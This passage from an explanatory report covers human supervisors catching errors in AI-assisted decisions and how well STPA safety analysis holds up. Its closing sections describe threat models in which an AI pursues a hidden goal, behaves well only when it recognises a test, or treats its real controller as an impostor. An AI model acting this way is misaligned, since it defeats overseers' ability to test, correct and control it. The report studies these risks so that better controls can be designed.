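In the benefits office, different people would fill in the table's cell for hazardous approval timing in opposite ways. A finance official would enter late approvals, which let money go to people who have found work, while a claimant would enter early ones, which stop a family's money before the family has opened the letter. An analyst who lists only one of these losses will miss the timing that causes the other.

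The choice also affects the requirements. Suppose again that the office stops 20,000 payments a year and that 1,000 of these stops are wrong. If it waited two weeks after each recommendation so that the household could reply, it might spare up to 1,000 households a wrongful stop. But it would also pay the other 19,000 for two weeks in which they were not entitled to the money, and it might not recover all of it. An analyst can describe this trade-off but cannot decide which loss matters more. The losses that de Troya and colleagues list for the Dutch tool include wrongful denial and the inability to contest a decision, but not overpayment, which a finance ministry would probably have put first.

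The system boundary matters just as much. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around whatever the system's designers can control, so its position depends on who counts as a designer. A contractor doing the analysis will probably include only the software. The contractor may find the faulty income rule, but will treat the caseworker's five minutes per file as a fixed part of the environment. The head of the agency can change caseloads, so an analysis for the head should include them. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that decisions about what to leave out of a model are political, and that people should examine who makes them.

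Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe found in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* that the agencies running Dutch social security face conflicting demands. They must serve claimants while catching fraud, and meet individual needs while treating everyone alike. Politicians have also changed their priorities, from efficiency and fraud in the early 2010s to careful treatment of citizens after the childcare benefits scandal, and recently back to efficiency. An agency that ranked its losses in 2012 would probably have ranked them differently ten years later, so it would have to repeat the first step of the analysis even if its software had not changed.

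Segeren and colleagues therefore studied the interests and powers of everyone involved before they began their STPA. They found that interest groups had little formal power and had to rely on informal influence. Inviting such groups to a workshop does not give them formal power, and an agency may not even invite them. The fundamental rights assessment in the Dutch city was meant to include civil society organisations and citizens, but the city lacked the capacity to involve them.

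De Troya and colleagues worked with ombudsmen and civil society organisations instead of claimants, arguing that people can recognise an injustice without special knowledge but often need legal or technical expertise to seek redress. This is a good reason to ask experts to criticise a map of the control structure, but a weaker one for leaving claimants out of the first step, naming losses, which takes no expertise. An ombudsman mostly meets people who have complained. Claimants who never complained could tell the office how long they can manage without a payment, or that its letters arrive after the deadline for replying.

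The office might still reject a loss that claimants name, for example because preventing it would cost too much. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to record any losses they exclude. If the office also recorded who made the decision and why, an auditor or a court could question the exclusion later.

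## How well do human supervisors catch errors when tested?

An analyst using STPA can show that a caseworker might approve a wrongful stop, but not how often caseworkers would do so. To measure that rate, researchers either give supervisors an automated controller that makes mistakes and count how many they catch, or compare an organisation's decisions with and without human review.

The number of errors supervisors catch means little without a standard. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) suggest two. The person and the machine together should do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Neither result is guaranteed, and *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists the belief that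 combining people and machines gives better results as a common false assumption.

### A failing heart-sound classifier

Schlicker and colleagues tested 48 physicians, 18 of them medical students in their final year. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They were told that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand. It was correct for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

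The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block, when the classifier was good, they did worse than the classifier. In the other three, when it was bad, they did better than the classifier but worse than physicians judging the same sounds without it.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did. The physicians had sensed some problem but partly blamed themselves. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the classifier, even though their unaided judgement remained just as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led physicians to doubt what they heard.

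The procedure gave the physicians no feedback on whether they had been right. Without feedback, a supervisor can discover that a classifier is failing only by repeatedly trusting their own judgement over the classifier's.

### Does it help to form a view first?

Half of the physicians recorded their own classification before seeing the recommendation, which the researchers expected to protect them. In the last block, this group got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. Their unaided answers had been more accurate than their final ones, so they must have changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

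This is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the groups did about equally well over all four blocks. Every recommendation in the last heart-sound block was wrong, so accuracy there is the share of recommendations that physicians rejected, and those who had formed a view first rejected fewer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports the opposite pattern, in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before making their own judgement deferred to it more.

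The tasks may explain the difference. In the Columbia research, physicians deferred most when they read a language model's explanation first, which can shape how they think about a case, whereas the heart-sound classifier gave a one-word answer. Either way, recording first judgements is a more reliable way to measure deference than to prevent it.

### Code that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people supervising an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Each person completed six tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

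They distinguish three kinds of oversight, which gave very different pictures of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| Oversight | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived | How well people think they checked | In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Behavioural | What they visibly did to check | In 65 of 71 tasks, they did more than run the required checks |
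| Effective | Whether they found and fixed the defect | They did so in 28 of 71 tasks |

Most participants checked the agent's work, but often not in a way that could expose the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 of the 71 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those they did not realise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

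Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Detection also varied from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, so the overall rate depends as much on the defects the researchers chose as on the participants.

Participants readily identified the defects that made the checks fail, but they could hardly ignore these defects because they could not submit their work until the checks passed. A failed check may also have made them more alert for a while. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so the effect may not be reliable.

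### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents can also ask for permission before they run a command, which may mean hundreds of requests in a project. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

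Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing most such requests with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Even so, the result is far too low for a company to rely on such approvals as its main protection. The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands but, as Willison points out, let the other 11 per cent through.

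In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of an agent's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of its plans. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. The difference suggests that people think harder about plans, although they may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

Some users stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more autonomy. Yet experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to an Anthropic analysis reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*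 (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when needed, while The Decoder argues that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but more than 90 per cent of turns still pass without an interruption. These figures measure what Dissanayake and colleagues call behavioural oversight. They do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments, and experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks that go wrong more often.

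### Hiring and lending

A biased recommendation is harder to catch than a dangerous command because the bias may be visible only across many decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided without advice, another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

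The professionals followed both models equally often, and their review did not prevent the biased model from producing discriminatory choices. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

Inattention is only one possible explanation. The experiment paid professionals based on the performance of an applicant they chose, and the biased model predicted performance more accurately in the researchers' tests. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. In Ashby's terms, they lacked a clear goal as well as a good model of the software.

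In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of particular races. Participants chose the candidates the AI favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, but chose equally across groups without AI advice, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026). HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious bias.

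*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports more encouraging results on the gender fairness of recruiters' shortlists, measured by a ratio on which higher is fairer. AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Recruiters' selections from those recommendations scored 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 scored by recruiters who searched by hand without recommendations. The results were fairest when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then kept searching themselves.

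### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. MiDAS decided some cases alone and passed others to staff. The agency later reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

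| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93 per cent error rate cited in many accounts, and reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), covers only the first batch of cases the state reviewed. At that point, the state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*.

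Cases with an investigator were reversed about half as often as the others, but the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer, so some of the difference may come from the cases rather than the investigators. Even with an investigator, 44 per cent of accusations were unsupported, so the safeguard was a poor one.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains why staff missed so many mistakes. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72 per cent of the reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year, so staff who followed the rule repeated its errors. Reversals for all other reasons made up only about 13 per cent of the cases reviewed. In 15 per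 cent of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new.

A reversal did not always mean that the agency owed the person money. The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do. It also said that in most reversals the person had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud.

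### A risk score that helped

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (n = 4,681) in an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions and were free to ignore it.

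Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. They also investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they were not simply following the score. Their notes suggest that the score prompted them to consider matters it did not cover, such as recent changes in the family. The teams also knew the details of the current allegation, while the algorithm used only past records.

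Grimon and Mills estimate that workers who had the algorithm's score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They calculated this from the trial's data because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm made the decisions itself. Gaps in harm between richer and poorer children and between ethnic groups also appeared to narrow, but the reductions were not statistically significant.

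### Two results from mammograms

Studies of breast screening include some of the worst and best results for human supervision. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

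*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every examination in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect cancers. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*).

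| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent with AI-supported screening. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure.

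Most of the improvement in the first row comes from extra cancers found at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers found between screenings fell by much less, about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have been safely left until the next screening, or might never have caused harm. The Cancer Prevention Organization's experts think the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

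The two results can both be true. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the software is wrong, and made it wrong in 30 per cent of the test cases. Gommers and colleagues measured the result for all women in the trial, including those whose cancer the software helped to find. If software helps radiologists find more cancers than it causes them to miss, screening can improve even though they would miss many of its mistakes. The trial therefore supports this way of organising screening, but is not evidence that radiologists are good at catching AI errors. According to AJMC, Gommers said the trial did not support replacing radiologists either, because at least one still had to read each examination.

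### Why results differ

The software's error rate matters more than one might expect. Suppose a caseworker rejects 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of right ones.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Good software | Poor software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 300 |
| Wrong ones the caseworker rejects | 12 | 180 |
| Right ones the caseworker rejects | 49 | 35 |
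| Correct decisions by the software alone | 980 | 700 |
| Correct decisions after review | 943 | 845 |

The same caseworker greatly improves the poor software's results and slightly worsens the good software's. This could explain why the physicians did worse than a classifier that was right 90 per cent of the time. It also fits a study of 15 service-sector firms, cited in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), in which managers who made exceptions more often tended to make worse hires. But counting correct decisions gives every error the same weight. An office might accept 49 overpayments, some of which it can recover, to stop 12 families from losing their rent money.

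When errors are rare, supervisors also have less reason to stay alert, as the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests. A visible failure can make them more alert again, at least briefly.

Independent evidence seems to matter most for catching errors. The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, while Michigan's staff applied the same averaging rule as the computer. An explanation from the software is a poor substitute for such evidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an older study in which clinicians using a biased model were right 61.7 per cent of the time without its explanations and 63.9 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

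More time helps people catch errors if they use it to look for the right thing. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, though part of the difference may be the time it took to fix the defect. The social workers had only minutes for each family, but they could divide the work with colleagues and had a score that summarised the family's history.

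Feedback may help too. After the programmers saw their results halfway through the study, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 per cent, although practice may also have contributed. Their confidence barely changed. Even good feedback may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

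The studies compared here differ in many other ways. No experiment among them varied all five conditions, so the relative importance of the conditions is a judgement.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Experimenters need frequent errors to collect enough data on detection. If a classifier were wrong 2 per cent of the time, a test with 40 heart sounds would contain fewer than one mistake on average. Laboratory studies therefore provide little evidence about supervisors who go weeks between errors, and their detection rate could well be lower than the rate measured in experiments.

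Other differences could make laboratory results too pessimistic. Participants may take less care because their mistakes harm nobody. A physician with a real patient can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, whereas the heart-sound participants had only a recording, a picture of it and a few details about the patient.

Prepared material can also make software look more useful than it is. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators made their own ultrasound scans of the same five patients. The software's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator. Its advice did not improve the operators' biopsy decisions, which were right 69.8 per cent of the time before the advice and 69.2 per cent after.

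Field data avoid these problems, but an organisation often does not know which decisions were wrong. Michigan learned its error rates only by reopening 62,784 cases, about two years after it stopped letting the computer decide alone.

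## How well does the theory itself hold up?

Safety analysts may miss hazards, just as supervisors miss many of the mistakes they are supposed to catch. According to the *STPA Handbook*, analysts who used STPA in comparative evaluations found every causal scenario that older methods had found and many more, in much less time. Some of these evaluations covered systems that had already had an accident the analysts hadn't been told about, and only the analysts using STPA found its cause.

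STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, is harder to test than STPA itself. After almost any accident, an investigator can name an unenforced constraint that would have prevented it, so it is hard to imagine an accident that would prove the model wrong. Researchers have therefore tested the methods based on it.

### STPA against older methods

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues note in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017) that people who helped develop STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons of it with methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). An FMEA analyst lists a system's components, asks how each could fail and traces the effects upwards. Sulaman and colleagues compared the two methods on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond.

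STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA identified 21. The researchers report that both methods identified 13 of these, while nine came only from STPA and eight only from FMEA. However, two of the broader STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so their list of matches leaves 11 STPA hazards without a counterpart, not the nine reported. Their percentages for each kind of hazard also imply 11, and give the following counts. Some hazards are counted under more than one kind.

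| Kind of hazard | Only STPA (11) | Only FMEA (8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software error | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 |

Only the STPA analyst listed braking with nothing to avoid, and only the FMEA analyst listed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which could stop a driver from taking over. The STPA analyst also gave more detailed causes, such as delayed signals. The two analyses took about the same time, but the researchers only estimated this afterwards.

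One person applied each method, so differences in the results could come from the analysts as well as the methods. The FMEA analyst had about 20 years of industry experience, and the STPA analyst had about five years in research. Still, the eight hazards that STPA missed show that the handbook's result does not always hold. The comparison provides little evidence about human supervision because neither analyst found any human errors. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, although it relies on the driver to respond to a warning.

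In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tried four methods in three one-day workshops in 2021. The workshops covered driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely operated coal plant. Each had eight or nine participants from the mining industry, who spent about 75 minutes on each method and then rated it from 1 to 5.

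| Method | Main focus | Effectiveness | Ease of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAfER | How operators make decisions | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | Control and feedback | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | Open discussion of hazards | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA (FMEA with a ranking of failures) | Equipment failures | 3.70 | 3.63 |

The differences in effectiveness are small, and the scores measure opinions after a brief trial, not hazards found. The researchers did not collect the surveys planned for after the haul truck workshop, so the scores are not good evidence about driverless trucks. All four methods produced similar information in the workshops. Participants liked STPA's control diagram, which helped them agree on how the system worked. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough and suggested combining parts of several.

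### Would the same analyst find the same risks twice?

A method is reliable if it gives similar results when the same analyst repeats an analysis later (intra-rater reliability) or when different analysts carry it out (inter-rater reliability). It is valid if its results are correct. Researchers often test validity by comparing an analyst's list of risks with a list made by experts.

Each possible risk then falls into one of four groups. A hit is on both lists, a miss is only on the experts' list, a false alarm is only on the analyst's, and a correct rejection is on neither. Hulme, in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, combined the four counts into a single score, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

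MCC = (h × r - f × m) / √((h + f)(h + m)(r + f)(r + m))

Here h is the number of hits, m misses, f false alarms and r correct rejections. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose the experts accept 50 of 100 possible risks. An analyst who lists 35 of those 50, plus 15 that the experts rejected, scores 0.4. An analyst who lists 45 of the 50, plus 30 that the experts rejected, scores only 0.35, despite finding more of the experts' risks.

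*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other systems-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate intra-rater reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

The validity result depends on the experts being right. If an analyst finds a real danger that the experts overlooked, the finding counts as a false alarm. The experts may also have a stake in the method. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a test of Net-HARMS, two of the paper's authors developed the expert analysis, which other specialists then reviewed.

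The reliability result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on an expert standard. If an analyst studies an unchanged system twice and lists different risks, at least one of the lists is incomplete or wrong. The Net-HARMS test suggests a partial remedy, because individual participants did poorly but their pooled results were significantly more valid. An organisation could ask several people to apply STPA separately and then merge their lists.

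Tests of CAST, the accident analysis method based on STAMP, gave similar results. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that analyses made with CAST, or with the alternative methods AcciMap and AcciNet, did not agree satisfactorily with an expert analysis. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024) had 30 expert analysts use the same three methods. Analysts agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST, but agreement was only weak to moderate for all three methods. CAST's fixed procedure may help, but two analysts using it cannot be expected to draw the same control structure.

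Analysts' recommendations may also differ. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four studies of the South Korean Sewol ferry accident that used STAMP or AcciMap. In an earlier conference version, Filho and colleagues (2017) found that each study's recommendations reflected the analyst's focus and knowledge.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out that an analyst's judgements are at least open to audit. However, outsiders can audit them only if they can see the control structure and the scenarios, not just a company's conclusions.

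### Two analyses from radiotherapy

Two hospital studies show how large a real analysis can become. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) examines a machine that tracks a tumour as the patient moves and adjusts the radiation automatically. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) examines one that updates the treatment plan from a new scan at each session. Staff check the updated plan while the patient waits.

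| | Tumour tracking | New plan at each session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control actions | 21 | 119 |
| Unsafe control actions | 108 | 496 |
| Causes | 595 scenarios | 2,026 instances of 12 recurring causes |
| Selected for further work | 61 scenarios | 239 unsafe control actions |
| Basis for selection | How interesting the clinical team found them | Whether existing checks might miss them |

Both teams found four or five unsafe actions per control action, so the totals depend largely on how finely each team divided the work. The second analysis is therefore not necessarily more thorough, nor is its machine necessarily more dangerous.

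Hindmarsh and colleagues found that a radiation therapist could wrongly assume that the default tracking settings suit every patient. Staff could also work out better settings for a patient but record them in the wrong place, so the next therapist would not use them. The department planned to test how the settings affect tracking and to write guidance for staff.

Foote and colleagues found that most unsafe actions came from interactions between staff and the system, not from system failures. The most common causes were distraction or forgetting a step, rushing, and poor training. The hospital introduced a qualification programme for staff, a team meeting before each treatment and a review by a second physicist afterwards. The researchers say these steps did not stop unsafe actions but helped limit their effects. They could not measure the change in error rates because they revised the analysis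 and the working procedures at the same time.

After more than 600 treatment sessions, nobody at the hospital had seen an unsafe control action that was missing from Foote and colleagues' STPA analysis. A team that had used FMEA on the same model of machine found several unanticipated failures in its first year. This comparison may favour STPA less than it seems to, because Foote and colleagues kept updating their analysis during the first year of treatment, so some of its apparent predictions may have come from experience.

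### Ranking without probabilities

A hospital cannot work on 595 scenarios at once, and STPA does not rank them by likelihood or severity. Hindmarsh and colleagues call this an inherent limitation. They ranked the scenarios by how interesting the clinical team found them, but they warn that other hospitals cannot rely on this ranking, which partly reflected the team's recent experience.

Defenders of STPA reply that a ranking based on invented numbers can be worse than none. In FMEA, analysts typically score each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. Sulaman and colleagues scored each factor from 1 to 5. A failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, while an attacker posing as one of the car's sensors scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that the score for the attack is misleading. An attacker chooses when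 to attack, so there may be no stable frequency to estimate.

Many scenarios are easier to count. For example, the benefits office could find out how many claimants receive four-weekly wages and how often the software misreads those wages. STPA allows an office to use such figures to decide what to fix first. The objection is therefore strongest against an organisation that has records and does not use them. Neither STPA nor FMEA can provide a trustworthy probability for events that have never happened.

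### Is it worth the hours?

Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an analysis like theirs would take an experienced team 200 to 250 hours, the equivalent of one person working full-time for five to seven weeks. A first analysis would take longer. Comparative studies do not settle whether STPA takes less effort than older methods. The handbook says it does, but Sulaman and colleagues saw no major difference.

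Many organisations do not use systems-based methods at all. For *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021) interviewed 29 safety experts individually and in groups. They confirmed earlier findings that practitioners are slower than researchers to adopt these methods.

Later analyses take less work. When the system changes, analysts need to revise only the affected parts, and a second hospital can start from the first one's analysis, provided it checks each step against its own equipment and staff. For a radiotherapy machine or a national benefits system, a few weeks' work seems small compared with the possible harm. A small council that buys a decision tool may reasonably expect the supplier to pay for most of the analysis, but it would still have to examine how its own staff use the tool.

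### Organisations are not thermostats

STAMP's hierarchy of controllers assumes that someone can decide what the constraints should be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* points out that governments, companies and civil society may agree that AI needs constraints but disagree about which ones. It cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always meet a few basic fairness conditions.

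Suppose three groups rank the losses that the benefits office should prevent, with the worst first.

| Group | Worst | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Hardship | Wasted money | No way to appeal |
| Finance ministry | Wasted money | No way to appeal | Hardship |
| Ombudsman | No way to appeal | Hardship | Wasted money |

Two of the three groups think hardship is worse than wasted money, two think wasted money is worse than having no way to appeal, and two think having no way to appeal is worse than hardship. Each group has a consistent ranking, but majority voting cannot produce one. The office can still choose, but someone must have the authority to do so.

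Elections cause another difficulty because the households at the bottom of the control structure also vote for the legislature at the top. Voters can change the system's goals as well as report on its state, so an analyst who draws an election as feedback leaves out part of what it does.

Control diagrams can still reveal faults in a political organisation. An analyst could show the Robodebt officials' misleading answers to the Ombudsman as false feedback and recommend giving him another source of information. But the diagram would not show why the officials wanted to mislead him, and an investigator would need to understand that to prevent it from happening again. Sociologists and historians may be better equipped to find out.

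### Does it prevent accidents?

The tests described above measured the hazards analysts found, how much analysts agreed, and what participants thought of the methods. None compared accident rates with and without STPA.

Such a comparison would need a great deal of data. Suppose one treatment in 10,000 causes serious harm and using STPA halves that rate. Researchers would need about 470,000 treatments in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to assign hospitals to the groups at random, because hospitals that choose STPA may already be more careful than others.

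Lesser errors are more common, so hospitals could count those instead. They could introduce STPA's recommendations at different times in different departments and compare error rates before and after each change. Better reporting might make errors appear to increase, so researchers would need independent checks of a random sample of treatments.

Because evidence about accidents is lacking, a company should not present a completed STPA as proof that its system is safe. The analysis is better evidence of what the company knew about and could have fixed. The lack of evidence is not a reason to prefer FMEA, though. One FMEA study that Foote and colleagues cite reported success as lower risk scores, which are themselves a team's estimates.

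### When the software changes

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, objects that STPA assumes analysts can identify most hazards and constraints at the design stage, although AI components may change their behaviour in use. He also argues that analysts cannot examine every possible system state, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

STPA analysts do not need to examine every state, because they work backwards from hazards and group similar situations. Harel's point about change is harder to answer. When the benefits office's supplier replaced the software with a more accurate version, more families lost their money because caseworkers did not know about its new weakness. The control diagram would have looked the same before and after the update. Hindmarsh and colleagues suggest checking the diagram once a year and then confirming that the scenarios and safeguards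 are still valid, but a supplier may update software many times a year.

Harel proposes that the system itself should check as it runs whether its parts are still working under the same assumptions, and switch to a safe mode if they are not. But designers would have to define in advance which assumptions to check and what counts as safe.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies several methods to a hypothetical AI company whose software engineers use a coding agent. The researchers based the company's controls on public documents. With STPA, they found that staff could be too late in ordering the agent to stop, because a warning was stuck in a queue or the decision procedure was slow. With FRAM, they found that a new model could suddenly make the company's monitoring unsuitable, because the company had tuned it to the old model. Safeguards could also weaken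 gradually, for example if staff kept adding exceptions to the agent's restrictions while reviewers had more and more code to check.

A third method, STECA, checks a plan for missing responsibilities before anyone analyses the system in detail. The researchers applied it to a composite of published safety frameworks and related documents, including regulation. They found a named controller who could expand an AI system's use, but none who could restrict it. Real companies may have given someone that power internally without publishing the fact. The study shows what the methods can reveal about a plausible company, but not how often these hazards occur in real ones.

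### When the software has aims of its own

An AI system might also resist control. FRAM is poorly suited to this case because it assumes that variations come from people and systems doing their best, not from deliberate attempts to evade controls. STPA can represent such attempts as reasons why a command is not carried out or why feedback is false. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists several:

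- Training gives the AI a different goal from the one its developers intended, and their tests do not reveal the difference.
- The AI behaves well during tests because it recognises them, then pursues its own goal in use.
- The AI interferes with the check on who is giving orders, so that it can treat its real controller as an impostor.
- People know they should switch the AI off but depend on it too much to do so.

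The framework covers only one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI. It leaves out AI systems that act as controllers or assist human controllers, groups of AI agents, and the managers and regulators above the human controller. Many supervised decision systems are therefore outside its scope, including the benefits office, where the software helps to control a household's payments. The researchers who designed the framework tried it on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency's AI that monitors chats for bomb threats. They found it straightforward to use, but people who didn't design it may not.

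There is no evidence on whether it would work for AI far more capable than people, and they leave the question open. They note that a chief executive already controls an organisation that collectively knows far more than the executive does, but accept that an AI could differ from an organisation in its speed and in how widely it could deceive. An STPA analyst can list only the ways around a control that someone has thought of, and a more capable AI might find others.

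They also suggest that modelling an uncontrollable system could help its designers see that they should not build it. This would work only if the designers had evidence about how the AI would respond to commands.

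## What gives a human supervisor real control?

Any controller needs a goal, the power to act, the power to observe and a model of the process, but these conditions do not tell a benefits office what to buy or whom to hire. For a caseworker who reviews recommendations to stop payments, they lead to five practical requirements:

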